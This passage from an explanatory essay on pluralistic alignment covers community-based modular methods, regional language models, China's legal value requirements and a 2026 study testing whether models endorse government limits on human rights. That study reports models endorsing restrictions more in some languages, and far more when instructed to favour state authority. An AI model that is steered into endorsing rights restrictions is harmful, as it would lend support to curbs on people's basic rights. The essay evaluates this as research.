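Here pᵢ(y) is the probability of answer y given community i's comment, and wᵢ is that community's share of the population. Suppose older people make up 70% of B and younger people 30%. If the model sides with the parents 90% of the time after the older community's comment and 20% of the time after the younger one's, the combined probability of siding with the parents is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69.

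Feng and colleagues found improvements on all three forms of pluralism across six large models. With this design, developers can fairly easily add a community they overlooked, because they don't have to retrain the large model. But they still choose the communities and their weights, and a small model trained on a community's online posts may reproduce the views of whoever posts most.

In a later paper, *VITAL*, Shetty and colleagues (2025) built a set of health questions on which people's values differ and used it to test existing pluralistic methods, including modular pluralism, on eight models. They concluded that these methods did not accommodate the range of beliefs about health well. Good results on general opinion questions may therefore not carry over to a specific field such as elderly care.

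### When the assistant has to act

Pluralism is harder when an assistant acts as well as advises. Suppose a care home has one free place and will hold it until Friday. The son has given the assistant access to his email and asks it to handle the application.

An Overton reply can describe the arguments on both sides, but the assistant must still either send the form or not send it. Asking the family to decide is often the best first step. If nobody answers by Friday, however, the place goes to someone else, and the mother stays at home because the assistant waited.

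A steerable assistant needs to be told whose perspective to take, and the son is the one giving the instructions. A distributional assistant that matched its choices to opinion in B might send the form for seven in ten such families and let the place lapse for the rest, regardless of what each family wanted.

The company would do better to settle who is entitled to make the decision. It could, for example, program the assistant so that it can't submit an application for another adult until that person has confirmed it. This would be a technical norm in Van de Poel's sense, and it would apply regardless of any bias in the model. It would also impose something close to A's norm on families in B. The company would have to justify that, perhaps by arguing that a person who understands the choice has a right to a say in where she lives.

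### Models for a country or region

Another response is to give each society its own model. The Tribune lists several such projects, including Indonesia's Sahabat-AI, Latin America's Latam-GPT, Nigeria's N-ATLaS and Egypt's Horus. Its article summarises a report by Chromatics AI, whose founder promotes "bespoke culture AI", so the company has a stake in the report's case for such models.

Most of these projects start by changing the training data. Chile's national AI centre coordinates Latam-GPT, a project that collects text from institutions across Latin America. Much of this text was missing from earlier training sets. AI Singapore, a government-backed programme, builds its SEA-LION family of models by continuing the pretraining of existing models on text in Southeast Asian languages and then tuning them on instructions in those languages.

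Starting from an existing model saves money, but the new model inherits what the old one learned. Recent SEA-LION models started from models by Google, Meta and Alibaba, and Sahabat-AI built on SEA-LION. An Indonesian family using Sahabat-AI may therefore get advice whose values come partly from models built in California, though later training may have changed those values. Survey training had unpredictable effects on Qwen and Bielik, so Sahabat-AI's developers would have to test the model to find out.

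Commercial developers face a similar problem when they adapt a product to one country. The Tribune reports that Amazon used reinforcement learning and custom training data to adapt its Alexa+ assistant to Mexico without reducing its performance in other languages.

Most tests of regional models measure whether a model can translate, summarise, reason and follow instructions in local languages, or whether it knows local facts. These tests would miss a model that gives advice in fluent Indonesian but with an outsider's priorities.

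Kalahi, a Filipino test from 2024 that AI Singapore includes in its evaluation suite, comes closer to measuring values. Native speakers wrote 150 prompts about everyday situations to check whether a model's reply resembles what an average Filipino would say or do. The best model got 46% right, compared with 89% for Filipino participants. The test still mixes knowledge of customs with values, and because its standard is the average Filipino, it counts a dissenting reply as wrong. It also doesn't show whether regional training improves scores. Finding out would require comparing a regional model with the model it was built from on contested questions, with local people judging the answers.

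### Official values as a legal duty in China

In China, the state sets by law the values AI services must uphold. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. They require providers and users to uphold the "core socialist values" and prohibit content that, among other things, incites people to subvert state power or undermines national unity. They also require providers to take measures against discrimination by ethnicity, belief, sex, age and other characteristics.

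China's official list of core socialist values has twelve items, including democracy, freedom, equality, justice, harmony and patriotism. People in very different societies would endorse most of these words. The state's influence comes from its power to interpret them, as a 2024 technical standard shows. Under that standard, a developer keeps a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and a model has to give acceptable answers to at least 90% of a sample. The model should refuse at least 95% of the questions in one set and at most 5% in another. The second set includes questions about China's political system, culture and history, so a model can't pass by refusing every sensitive subject.

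This approach applies Van de Poel's value hierarchy, with a government in charge of every step. It avoids much of the vagueness of a principle like "respect for parents". But official values may differ from the values people in China hold, and the rules give little guidance on family life.

Other governments also try to influence the values of AI systems. A US executive order of July 2025 requires federal agencies to buy only language models that meet its standards of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Unlike the Chinese rules, which cover what the public can use, the order covers government purchases. *From tech wars to tech culture wars?* (2026) describes how governments and businesses cause tension within societies, as well as between them, when they deliberately shape the values of AI systems.

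### Whether a human-rights floor holds

If human rights are to set outer limits for every version of an assistant, models have to respect those limits in each language and under different instructions. Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026) tested this on eleven models in *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* They used GPT-4.1 to write 144 scenarios in which a government restricts a right in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The scenarios covered 24 articles, minor and severe restrictions, and three situations: no emergency, civil unrest and a natural disaster. Software translated them from English into seven other languages, making 1,152 in total.

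The models mostly replied in free text, and GPT-4.1 scored each reply from 1 (strongly rejects the restriction) to 5 (strongly endorses it). A 4 means the model accepts the restriction under certain conditions, which isn't always a failure. For example, a short curfew after an earthquake may be justified.

Most models endorsed restrictions more in Chinese and Hindi than in English. GPT-3.5 varied the most, averaging 2.82 in Spanish and 4.6 in Hindi. Some of the variation may come from translation, because software also translated the replies back into English before scoring. Samway and colleagues checked the translated scenarios by translating them back and found the meaning largely intact, but they advise particular caution about Zulu.

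Instructions had an even larger effect. In English, telling models to defend government authority instead of individual rights raised their average score by 3.10 points out of a possible 4. Gemma 3 27B normally scored 2.27, lower than almost every other model, but with this instruction it approached 5, while Claude Sonnet 4 reached only 2.4. The instruction affected Claude least in English, so its safety training may carry over only partly to other languages.

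Models were least willing to accept limits on freedom from torture, the presumption of innocence and recognition before the law. International law also bars states from suspending the first and last of these rights, even in an emergency. This is some evidence that models have learned a core set of rights, roughly the same one that lawyers would choose.

All the models accepted limits on economic, social and cultural rights more readily than limits on political and civil ones. This matters for the mother because the right to an adequate standard of living, which includes security in old age, is in the less protected group. The researchers suggest that models may give more weight to freedom from interference than to entitlements to resources. Their results only partly fit this explanation, because property and freedom of movement, which they class as civil rights, were among the rights the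 models most readily accepted limits on.

The form of the question also mattered. Four people also rated 20 of the scenarios. When the models chose a number from 1 to 5, none differed significantly from these people, but when they answered in free text, nine of the eleven did, mostly by endorsing restrictions more. Four people are too few to set a human standard, but a company that tested its assistant only with multiple-choice questions could have missed the difference.

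The scores are approximate. Two people who checked 100 replies gave the same score 56% of the time and were within one point of each other 95% of the time. Small differences between languages may therefore mean little, but a shift of three points is too large to be explained by scoring disagreement. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be harder to steer. The company would have to repeat the test on its own assistant, in B's language and with the standing instructions that services in B use.
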